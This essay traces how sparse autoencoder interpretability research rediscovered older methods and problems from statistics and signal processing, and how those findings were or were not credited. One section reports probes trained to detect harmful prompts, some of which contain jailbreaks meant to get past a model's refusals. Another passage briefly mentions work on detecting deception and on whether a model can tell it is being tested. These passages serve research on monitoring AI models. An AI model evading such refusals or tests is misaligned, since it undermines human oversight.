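Researchers also tried older methods and rejected them. Many of the Anthropic researchers behind *Towards Monosemanticity* ran early experiments with traditional dictionary learning, on toy problems and on small models trained on MNIST. Bricken and colleagues say this work gave them useful intuition and led to several improvements in their algorithms. They also say in their introduction that they preferred an SAE because standard dictionary learning had significant problems with overfitting. They don't report results for these experiments, so readers can't tell how close the older methods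 came to matching the SAE.

Conjecture's researchers tested a denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct an input after someone has added noise to it. A 2022 paper led by Trenton Bricken had found that such networks learn sparse features. The Conjecture researchers hoped that a little noise would widen the range of L1 penalties that worked, but the noise and the penalty interacted very little. A denoising autoencoder with no L1 penalty could also recover the planted features, but it needed more precise tuning than the L1 penalty did and usually scored very slightly lower, so they left it out of their other experiments.

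Software sometimes made older methods hard to test. Cunningham and colleagues used independent component analysis as a baseline, and it scored nearly as well as their SAEs in the later layers of the language model. One of them explained in an online comment that they had found no working version for graphics processors. They instead ran a standard version on ordinary processors, with between a tenth and a fiftieth as much data as the SAEs. The older method might have done better with more data.

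### Citations that did not lead to use

In December 2022, Conjecture's researchers described their method as a form of sparse coding and cited Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and later work by Scott Chen and David Donoho. Yet they and a couple of other researchers they had talked to were slightly surprised when the sparse autoencoder recovered the planted features.

The 1996 paper had already reported a successful test of this kind on artificial images. Conjecture's report cites the paper for the general method but doesn't mention the test. It also cites a textbook proof that minimizing an L1 norm can recover sparse combinations, and a 2022 paper showing that autoencoders can recover true features under certain constraints. Results like the textbook proof usually assume that the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. Olshausen and Field used a search to find the coefficients for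 each image, while an SAE computes them in one pass. The surprise was therefore partly reasonable, because the earlier results made success more likely but did not settle whether such a simple encoder would be enough.

Makhzani and Frey's paper is a different case, because Bricken and colleagues cited it for the right idea but wrongly classed it as work on disentanglement. They mentioned it once, as a use of TopK to encourage sparsity "and hence disentanglement". Disentanglement is the attempt to separate the distinct factors that vary in a dataset, such as an object's shape and color. Bricken and colleagues explained that this work typically looks for as many factors as the space has dimensions, while superposition implies that there are more. They also treated disentanglement as a matter of how to design and train a model, whereas they wanted to decompose an already trained model.

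The k-sparse autoencoder belongs with dictionary learning by the first criterion. Makhzani and Frey trained 1,000 units on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each, so their dictionary was overcomplete. Their method also works on any set of vectors, and OpenAI's researchers applied it to the activations of a trained language model eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared.

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues also listed replacements for the L1 penalty as future work, including variational autoencoders and other priors that favor sparsity. They did not say that the penalty makes activations too small.

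### Results that researchers derived and then credited

Wright and Lee Sharkey derived shrinkage in early 2024 from an example with a single feature, much like the earlier one-unit calculation. In the main text, they present it as a problem with SAEs. In the appendix, they note that the same effect is well known from the lasso, and they compare their remedy to the post-lasso approach in a 2009 paper by Alexandre Belloni and Victor Chernozhukov. They published the derivation and the credit together, but the order of the article doesn't show whether they found the older work before or after designing their experiments.

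Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged TRec, Konda and colleagues' version of the hard threshold, in *Jumping Ahead*, the second of their two 2024 papers. The name JumpReLU comes from Benjamin Erichson and colleagues, who proposed the function in 2019 as a defense against inputs designed to fool a classifier. At least two groups had thus published the function, for different purposes and under different names, before anyone used it in an SAE for a language model.

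### Results without credit

Shrinkage had also come up in an exchange below Conjecture's report, shortly before Wright and Sharkey published. Sharkey wrote a review of the report about a year after it appeared. He said there that the L1 penalty probably makes an SAE systematically underestimate activations, and that others had told him privately of seeing this in practice. A reader replied that he had previously thought an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction. He then worked out an example for himself. If an SAE has to reconstruct the number 2 with a single activation x, and its loss is

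(x − 2)² + |x|

then the best activation is 3/2 instead of 2.

Neither of them mentioned the lasso. This is better evidence of what people in the field knew than of a failure to give credit, since nobody expects a reference list in a comment. At least one attentive reader of SAE research did not know a basic fact about the penalty that most SAEs then used.

Resampling is harder to classify, because Bricken and colleagues' description of it doesn't show whether they borrowed it or found it again. Their procedure for replacing dead units closely matches a rule used with K-SVD, but the description doesn't name K-SVD. They relate the procedure instead to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network trains well because some small part of it happened to start with good weights. On that view, resampling gives the SAE more chances to start a unit in a good place. Deep-learning researchers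 would think of this comparison, while someone from signal processing would more likely have thought of K-SVD. But the team had tried several classic dictionary-learning methods, so some members may well have known the older rule and considered it too ordinary to cite.

Random baselines had a more recent precedent than the image papers of 2011. Around 2018, language researchers were training probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, critics then showed that many probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and researchers responded with better controls and simpler probes. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the same criticisms apply to SAEs, which are also used to read information from activations.

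When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with randomized weights, its units had a higher median score on automated interpretability than the units from the real model, but human raters preferred the units from the real model. The team attributed the difference to units for single tokens and reported these results in an appendix. Two years later, Heap and colleagues devoted a whole paper to the comparison.

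### The delays

The table gives an early, clear statement of each problem and the first discussion of it in SAE interpretability. Any of these problems may have been stated even earlier.

| Problem | Early clear statement | First SAE discussion | Earlier work cited there | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations too small | Tibshirani, 1996 | Sharkey's review, around the start of 2024 | None, but Wright and Sharkey cited the lasso soon afterwards | 28 years |
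| Arbitrary sparsity level | Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010 | Conjecture, 2022 | Sparse coding in general | 12 years |
| Dead units | Rumelhart and Zipser, 1985 | Conjecture, 2022 | None, though they call it a classic problem | 37 years |
| Encoder misses the best code | Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2008 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Dictionary learning in general | 15 years |
| Weak baselines | Coates and colleagues, 2011 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | None in the appendix on the randomized model | 12 years |

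These delays are long mainly because hardly anyone was training SAEs on language models before 2022. They are much shorter if counted from Conjecture's report. Wright and Sharkey connected shrinkage to the lasso 14 months after that report, and OpenAI's researchers adopted TopK after 18 months.

Researchers readily cited sparse coding as the general method, because they had looked for a way to decompose activations into sparse parts. They were less likely to cite earlier work on faults they noticed during training. Someone whose units stop activating can see the problem and try a fix right away without first searching the literature, and "dead neurons" is not an obvious search term for finding a 1985 paper on competitive learning.

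### Casper's criticism and the replies

In February 2023 the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper accused the AI safety community of isolating itself from related research. He wrote that most of its interpretability work came from a few places whose members knew one another, and that he had often heard people advise newcomers to start a project instead of reading widely. He had recently co-written a survey of interpretability methods. Only four of its 21 subsections relied substantially on the community's work, and only one dealt with circuits, the community's favorite approach, which tries to identify the parts of a network that together perform a computation.

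Casper gave several examples of ideas that the community had reinvented or renamed, of which superposition was the closest to SAEs. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had studied "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. Casper thought that Chris Olah and colleagues had engaged too little with this literature in their influential articles of 2017 and 2020, though he found the discussion by Elhage and colleagues in 2022 much more thorough. He also pointed to Arora's use of "superposition" and to a 1989 paper on "distributed coding". He believed that different vocabularies had kept two groups working on the same problem from learning from each other.

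Casper's charge is partly fair, because Arora's group had used the word "superposition" for nearly the same idea and had used sparse coding to separate the superposed vectors. The comparison with disentanglement is weaker because, as Bricken and colleagues later pointed out, a method that looks for only as many factors as there are dimensions can't find more. Casper's own examples also left out sparse coding and dictionary learning, the older literature that would soon matter most to the community, although Conjecture's SAE report was already two months old.

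Some commenters agreed strongly and described similar isolation in other areas of AI safety. Others objected. One argued that different groups often study the same thing under different names, and that this can help because each brings a different perspective. He added that, with hindsight, a critic can make almost any paper look unoriginal. He asked for cases where someone had claimed a result as new although a particular older paper had already made the same points with similar experiments. Another commenter defended reinvention, arguing that nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know, so a new description can help people see some of them.

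Casper accepted that a new description can be productive but saw no such benefit here. He objected mainly that the articles had started a line of research that caused confusion and duplicated effort, while disentanglement researchers had already produced useful methods for building more interpretable models. The missing citations concerned him less.

Asking for a particular older paper is a good test of whether an idea was rediscovered, and the SAE cases give mixed results. Refitting without a penalty passes, because the post-lasso makes the same correction for the same reason. Replacing an unused dictionary vector with a badly reconstructed input also passes. The Gated SAE does not, because no earlier paper discussed here trains a gate with its own penalty and a frozen decoder. Elhage and colleagues' toy models don't clearly pass either, because Casper named earlier versions of the concept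 but not of the experiments.

A similar exchange took place in September 2023, under the post where Cunningham and colleagues announced their paper. A reader asked whether they had searched the wider academic literature, since the paper seemed to have no related-work section and its introduction mostly cited other AI safety teams. He listed seven papers on sparse or interpretable networks. Two of them used the same rule as TopK, keeping only the k largest activations, and one of those two used it to make image classifiers harder to fool.

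One of the paper's authors replied that he had searched a fair amount, but only for sparse coding and ways to decompose a model's activations, and had found little apart from the 2021 transformer paper. He had seen almost none of the seven papers, called this a big hole in his knowledge, and promised to add more background. Most of the seven describe training a network to be sparse or interpretable from the start, so they would not have helped him much with an existing model. The exception is the k-largest rule. SAE researchers could read about it in the list nine months before OpenAI published its TopK results, but the list did not single it out as more useful than the other ideas.

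### Two interpretability communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain this separation historically. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) began publishing detailed analyses of neural networks around 2016. They founded a workshop on the subject in 2018, and their main conference added a track on it in 2020. They studied individual neurons, attention, probes and the geometry of word vectors.

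Meanwhile, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Saliency maps, then the dominant method, highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer. The distinction made sense for images, but in 2021 Olah and his colleagues moved to language models, where another community was already pursuing similar goals with similar methods. The newcomers they attracted often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

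The two groups also published in different places. Until the middle of 2023, the mechanistic group shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety argued against publishing at all, because it might speed up the development of dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers didn't know the mechanistic group existed. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers had little reason to look further back. One guide traced activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) to a 2022 paper, but two teams had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

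When the mechanistic group began submitting to academic conferences in 2023, NLP researchers complained on social media that it was reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree, and these posts are much of their evidence that NLP researchers resented the group. They sort papers into the two groups by their authors' backgrounds and professional networks, not by method, so the difference in citation habits partly follows from how they define the groups. They also credit the mechanistic group with bringing the field new popularity and resources, and they see signs that the two groups are coming together.

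The two communities' history explains some of the SAE cases better than others. Someone who followed NLP research could have met the k-sparse autoencoder through Subramanian's paper and learned from the dispute over probes to expect trouble from random baselines. But the lasso and K-SVD came from statistics and signal processing, outside both communities, so an NLP researcher who trained an SAE in 2022 might have missed them as easily as an interpretability researcher.

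Publishing habits may matter more. Journal and conference reviewers can ask for a discussion of related work before a paper appears, while forum readers can ask only afterwards, as Cunningham's reader did. Publishing on a forum is faster, but even insiders can credit the wrong work. When Sharkey reviewed Conjecture's report, a reader had apparently mistaken it for a reproduction of Anthropic's results, which came out ten months later. The reader corrected himself once someone pointed out the order.

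### Older methods in recent papers

SAE researchers now borrow openly from the older literature and keep the original names. In 2024, O'Neill and colleagues borrowed the amortization gap, and Ayonrinde and colleagues borrowed description length. Several papers used matching pursuit in 2025, and Chaudhry and colleagues used a version of the elastic net in 2026.

These researchers mostly borrow from regression and signal processing, whose methods already have names, proofs and algorithms. They have taken less from competitive learning, and Chaudhry and colleagues' penalty even does the opposite of DeSieno's 1988 rule from that field.

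## What the record shows about research taste

Reading old papers takes time that a researcher could spend on experiments, so a long delay doesn't by itself mean that SAE researchers chose badly. Dividing time well between the two is part of what researchers call taste. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, defines taste roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, in *My Research Process*, defines it more broadly to cover every open-ended decision in a project, such as which odd results to pursue and which experiments will settle a question. The essay *Two rules for good research taste* counts choosing which papers to read as part of taste.

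Research taste here means judgment about which problems, methods and tests are worth the time. Schulman (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, considers the choice of problem more important than technical skill. Hamming (1986), in his talk *You and Your Research*, said that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Superposition met that condition once SAEs seemed to work.

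Olah thinks taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Nanda adds that people improve faster at decisions whose results come back quickly. An SAE researcher can find out within days whether a new activation rule lowers the reconstruction error, but may wait years to find out whether SAEs are useful. As this would suggest, researchers fixed technical faults sooner than poor tests.

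### How much time reading would have saved

A fair estimate of the loss starts in October 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity* drew many researchers to SAEs. The savings below are rough upper limits because they assume that a reader would have found the right paper, seen that it applied, and persuaded others to use it.

| Problem | Progress after October 2023 | Most that earlier reading could have saved |
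|---|---|---|
| Activations too small | Refitting after 4 months, TopK after 8 | 8 months |
| Arbitrary sparsity level | No agreed solution | Some repeated training runs |
| Dead units | Resampling at once, AuxK after 8 months | Weeks of trial and error, and some wasted computation |
| Encoder misses the best code | Bricken and colleagues already knew of stronger encoders | Little |
| Weak baselines | Google DeepMind's negative results after 17 months | 17 months |

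Anyone who knew the lasso could have quickly predicted shrinkage from the loss function, but the lasso literature led only to a modest remedy, Wright and Sharkey's refit. The k-sparse autoencoder would have saved more time because it has no shrinkage, and Bricken and colleagues cited its paper. Still, the oversight did little harm, because researchers trained better SAEs and stopped using the old ones.

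Schulman recommends textbooks because a conference paper usually has one main idea and a background section too short to learn from. This is good advice for shrinkage, which standard statistics textbooks explain, so a reader would not have needed a lucky search to find it.

Missing the baselines was a more serious mistake because they affect whether a project is worth doing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, at first got promising results when they used SAEs to find spurious correlations, detect poor datasets and build probes that read several tokens. They then got similar results without SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls that this happened repeatedly and was discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to do better. Meanwhile, several groups spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given L0.

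It is less clear that older papers would have prevented this. The SAE papers of 2023 did include baselines, but these were mostly other ways to find directions without labels. Some researchers also already knew of a stronger baseline, the difference in means. In an online discussion that included the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, another participant recalled experiments from 2023 in which it worked very well for both classification and steering. That participant's group published the result only as one figure in a larger paper and didn't compare it with SAEs, which had barely appeared. A reader of the 2011 image papers could have learned to try simple methods, but not which one would work best on a language model.

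Researchers' incentives can also discourage them from reading old papers. Reading a hundred at two hours each takes five working weeks. That time is well spent if it gives everyone TopK several months earlier, but not for one person who wants a slightly lower loss on a current project.

### Starting with a simple method

Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over sparse coding largely because it scales, and Mendoza-Smith's later measurements give a rough idea of the difference in speed. Orthogonal matching pursuit, at 13,000 tokens per second, would take about seven days for a single pass over 8 billion activation vectors. A trained encoder, at 1.8 million tokens per second, would take 74 minutes. For the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used, the search would take 36 days and the encoder about six hours. The speeds come from different models and one particular search algorithm, so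 the ratio is more informative than the totals. A search was feasible at Bricken's scale, but a team that wants to train many dictionaries and learn from their faults can't easily wait a week for each.

The speed of the fixes also supports the choice. Wright and Sharkey, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published an improvement to the ReLU SAE within eight months, and all three could measure theirs against the same simple design. Schulman suggests, using made-up numbers, that a method giving a 10 per cent improvement should take about two lines of code, while one giving 50 per cent can take ten. TopK easily meets this standard, but spike-and-slab sparse coding probably doesn't, because it needs repeated approximations for every input.

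However, a preference for simplicity can't explain the L1 penalty. TopK is about as simple, was already nine years old, and would have spared researchers the search for a suitable λ.

An SAE is also simple only compared with sparse coding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with methods such as prompting or probing and designing new ones only when those fail. Under this rule, someone who wanted to detect or steer a known concept in 2023 should have tried simpler methods before an SAE. Someone looking for unknown concepts had more reason to use an SAE, but clustering was simpler, and neither Bricken nor Cunningham used it as a baseline.

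### Early advice that did not carry over

Nanda warns that taste often transfers poorly from other fields, and several recommendations in the older papers would have misled an SAE researcher. One is to use the same weights for encoding and decoding, as Makhzani and Frey did and Cunningham and colleagues still did in 2023.

Tied weights cause errors when dictionary vectors overlap. Suppose the earlier pair, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), are active with strengths 2 and 1. Applied to their sum, tied weights give 2.6 and 2.2. An encoder with the weights (1, −0.75) for a and (0, 1.25) for b recovers exactly 2 and 1, because each feature's weights have a zero dot product with the other feature's vector. No encoder can do this for every pair in an overcomplete dictionary, but one with its own weights can reduce the interference. Gao and colleagues kept the useful part of the advice by matching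 the encoder and decoder weights only at the start of training.

Makhzani and Frey advised using more active units at test time than in training, which gave them their best image classification results. The reverse works better for SAEs. Google DeepMind's team found that a dictionary reconstructs better with few active units if it was trained with more. The rules that push all units toward equal use also work poorly on text.

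Tuning by classification accuracy is a more mixed case. Chanin found that, on synthetic data, probing scores track dictionary quality. But a researcher who tunes for accuracy without limiting the number of units will tend to prefer denser codes, and could in principle do at least as well with the raw activations.

A reader in 2023 could have worked out in advance that some of this advice would apply to language models. Shrinkage follows from the loss function, so it affects text as much as images, and a two-vector example on paper is enough to show the weakness of tied weights. The best k and the benefit of extra units at test time, however, were judged by how well a classifier sorted digits and toys. Nobody could tell from those results whether either finding would hold for a researcher who wanted a short list of meaningful units.

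### Problems with weaker precedents

Even the case against tied weights looks different in light of feature absorption, a fault that SAE researchers described only in 2024. David Chanin and colleagues found that a unit for words beginning with S might be active on most such words but not on "short", because a unit for "short" already encoded the fact that it begins with S.

Training favors it because it lowers the sparsity penalty without making reconstruction worse. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, with a representing "begins with S" and b the word "short". When the word appears, the input is a + b. An accurate SAE activates two units at strength 1, for an L1 norm of 2. Alternatively, the "short" unit can use the vector (a + b)/√2 with an activation of 1.41, and the S unit can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good, and both L0 and the L1 norm are lower. A ReLU unit for S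 can do this with encoder weights a − b, which give 1 on a and 0 on a + b. Under tied weights, a − b would also have to be the unit's dictionary vector, which would spoil the reconstruction of a. The outdated advice to tie weights would therefore have given some protection against this problem, even though nobody was looking for it.

Older work contained possible remedies for absorption. In 2010 Rodolphe Jenatton and colleagues arranged dictionary vectors in a tree and allowed a vector to be active only if its parent was. That rule would keep the S unit on, but a researcher has to choose the tree's structure beforehand. In 2014 Oren Rippel and colleagues trained autoencoders whose first few units had to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Matryoshka SAEs use much the same idea and reduce absorption. But the 2010 and 2014 papers contained little to suggest that absorption would occur.

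The other three problems have closer precedents:

- **Feature splitting.** A larger dictionary often replaces one unit with several narrower ones. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single unit for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 units to 4,096. Anyone who has run k-means with more clusters has seen something similar, and statisticians had long argued about how to choose the number of clusters.
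- **Whether the model uses a feature.** Early sparse coding researchers rarely had to ask this, because they were describing photographs and not another network's computation. Neuroscientists did ask it about brains. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated neurons that respond to motion in one direction, and monkeys then reported that direction more often. Changing an SAE unit and watching the model's output follows the same logic.
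- **Training on billions of activations.** Julien Mairal and colleagues published an algorithm in 2009 that learns a dictionary from small batches and can handle millions of examples. The statistical idea carried over, but their work offered little help with storing billions of activation vectors or training 16 million units.

Someone who had read all the relevant work would therefore have expected feature splitting and known to test for use, but would probably still have been surprised by feature absorption.

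### Whether to continue

By March 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved from asking how to improve SAEs to asking whether they were worth the effort. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. They chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful requests, where they thought SAEs might have an advantage because a probe that uses only a few meaningful units should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

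The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on 3,850 new prompts from different datasets with different jailbreaks. A single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 units could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

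The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, and these did worse on the new prompts than probes on the original activations. The reconstruction probes weren't limited to a few units, so the SAE must have discarded relevant information, or at least made it harder to use.

Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. They also considered other groups' failures with probing, unlearning and steering, how narrow the successes were, and faults such as absorption. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. They kept SAEs as a tool, partly because SAE probes had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as brackets at the end of prompts. Removing those differences may have helped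 the linear probes, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not make sparse probes generalize better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers benefit from relying on a few understandable concepts, and its failure counts against interpretability in general. He is right about the sparse probes, but his objection doesn't apply to the full reconstruction result, because a perfect SAE would have lost nothing.

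Another participant suggested that the SAE might have learned the model's own concept of harm, which may differ from the benchmark's. Predicting the model's behavior requires knowing the model's concept, so a fairer test would be to use the SAE to predict behavior, such as whether the model will refuse. Nobody in the exchange reported running such a test.

Marks assigns only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unforeseen problems. He places more hope in cases where no available data can separate two causes. His example is the kind of task that SAEBench uses to test spurious correlation removal, in which profession and gender always coincide in a classifier's training data. A person can remove the SAE units concerned with gender without any labelled examples that separate the two. Deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that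 this weakens the evidence but not the argument. A skeptic in the same discussion doubted that such cases would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

Participants agreed more about what an SAE is. One called SAEs a neat unsupervised technique that belongs with clustering algorithms and is unlikely to find the model's "true" directions. Marks said he had always treated them as fancy clustering, and that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate account of a model had more to reconsider. Smith and colleagues also ask whether clustering or other dictionary-learning methods could have similar effects with fewer resources.

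In December 2025 the team described a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer models to choosing problems where it could measure progress. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model can tell it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that people can rarely foresee the payoff of the most important breakthroughs, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict theirs. This is a good reason to let some researchers pursue ideas without an obvious use, but a weaker reason to skip baselines, because a claim that SAEs improve classification or steering can be tested now.

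### One case without a control group

This evidence comes from one technique and a small number of teams over less than four years. No comparable group read the older literature thoroughly before starting, so the savings in the table are guesses. The choice of case also biases the answer, since SAEs attract this kind of scrutiny because they resemble older work. If someone read in 2011 that k-means had beaten a sparse autoencoder and dropped the idea, there would be no paper to count. In one of the replies Olah collected, Christian Szegedy says that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors' criticism. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, which also affects judgments of reading habits based on published successes.

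Whether SAEs were a good problem to choose is unsettled, so the case can't show whether their inventors had good taste overall. It does support a few habits that take little effort. Solving the one-unit case by hand would have revealed shrinkage before anyone trained a network. Describing a problem mathematically makes older work easier to find, since a search for "L1-penalized regression" turns up the lasso. In *My Research Process*, Nanda recommends asking how to find out as fast as possible that a direction is doomed. For SAEs meant to classify or steer, a linear probe and a difference in means would have been quick first checks.

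The case for reading much more widely is weaker. A five-week review by one person, shared with the whole field, would probably have been worth the time in 2023. Asking each new researcher to read back to 1985 would have taken far more time, and they would still have had to discover feature absorption themselves.
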